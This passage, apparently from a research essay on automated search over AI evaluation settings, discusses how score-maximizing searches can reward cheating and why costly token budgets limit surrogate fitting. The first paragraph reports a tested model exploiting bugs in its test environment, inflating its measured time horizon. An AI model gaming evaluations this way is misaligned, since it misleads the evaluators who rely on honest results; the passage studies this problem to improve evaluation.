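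A search that maximizes a score can also reward cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment so often that its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the task wording can affect how often a model cheats. If the scoring misses the cheating, a surrogate would learn which wordings encourage it, and the search would choose more of them. An evaluator can count detected cheating as failure and read the transcripts of the best configurations, but undetected cheating would still steer the search. A hand search has the same weakness, except that someone is already reading the transcripts.

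Finally, the tests that most need an efficient search may be too expensive to run often enough to fit a surrogate. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens averaged about $10 each, so testing one configuration on 100 tasks costs about $1,000, and the budget of $7,400 pays for seven configurations. Seven scores are too few to fit a surrogate or check one. An evaluator could fit the surrogate on cheaper runs with small token budgets, but AISI found that newer models gain more from additional tokens than older ones. Configurations may also differ in how much they gain, so the best one with a small token budget may not be the best with a large one.
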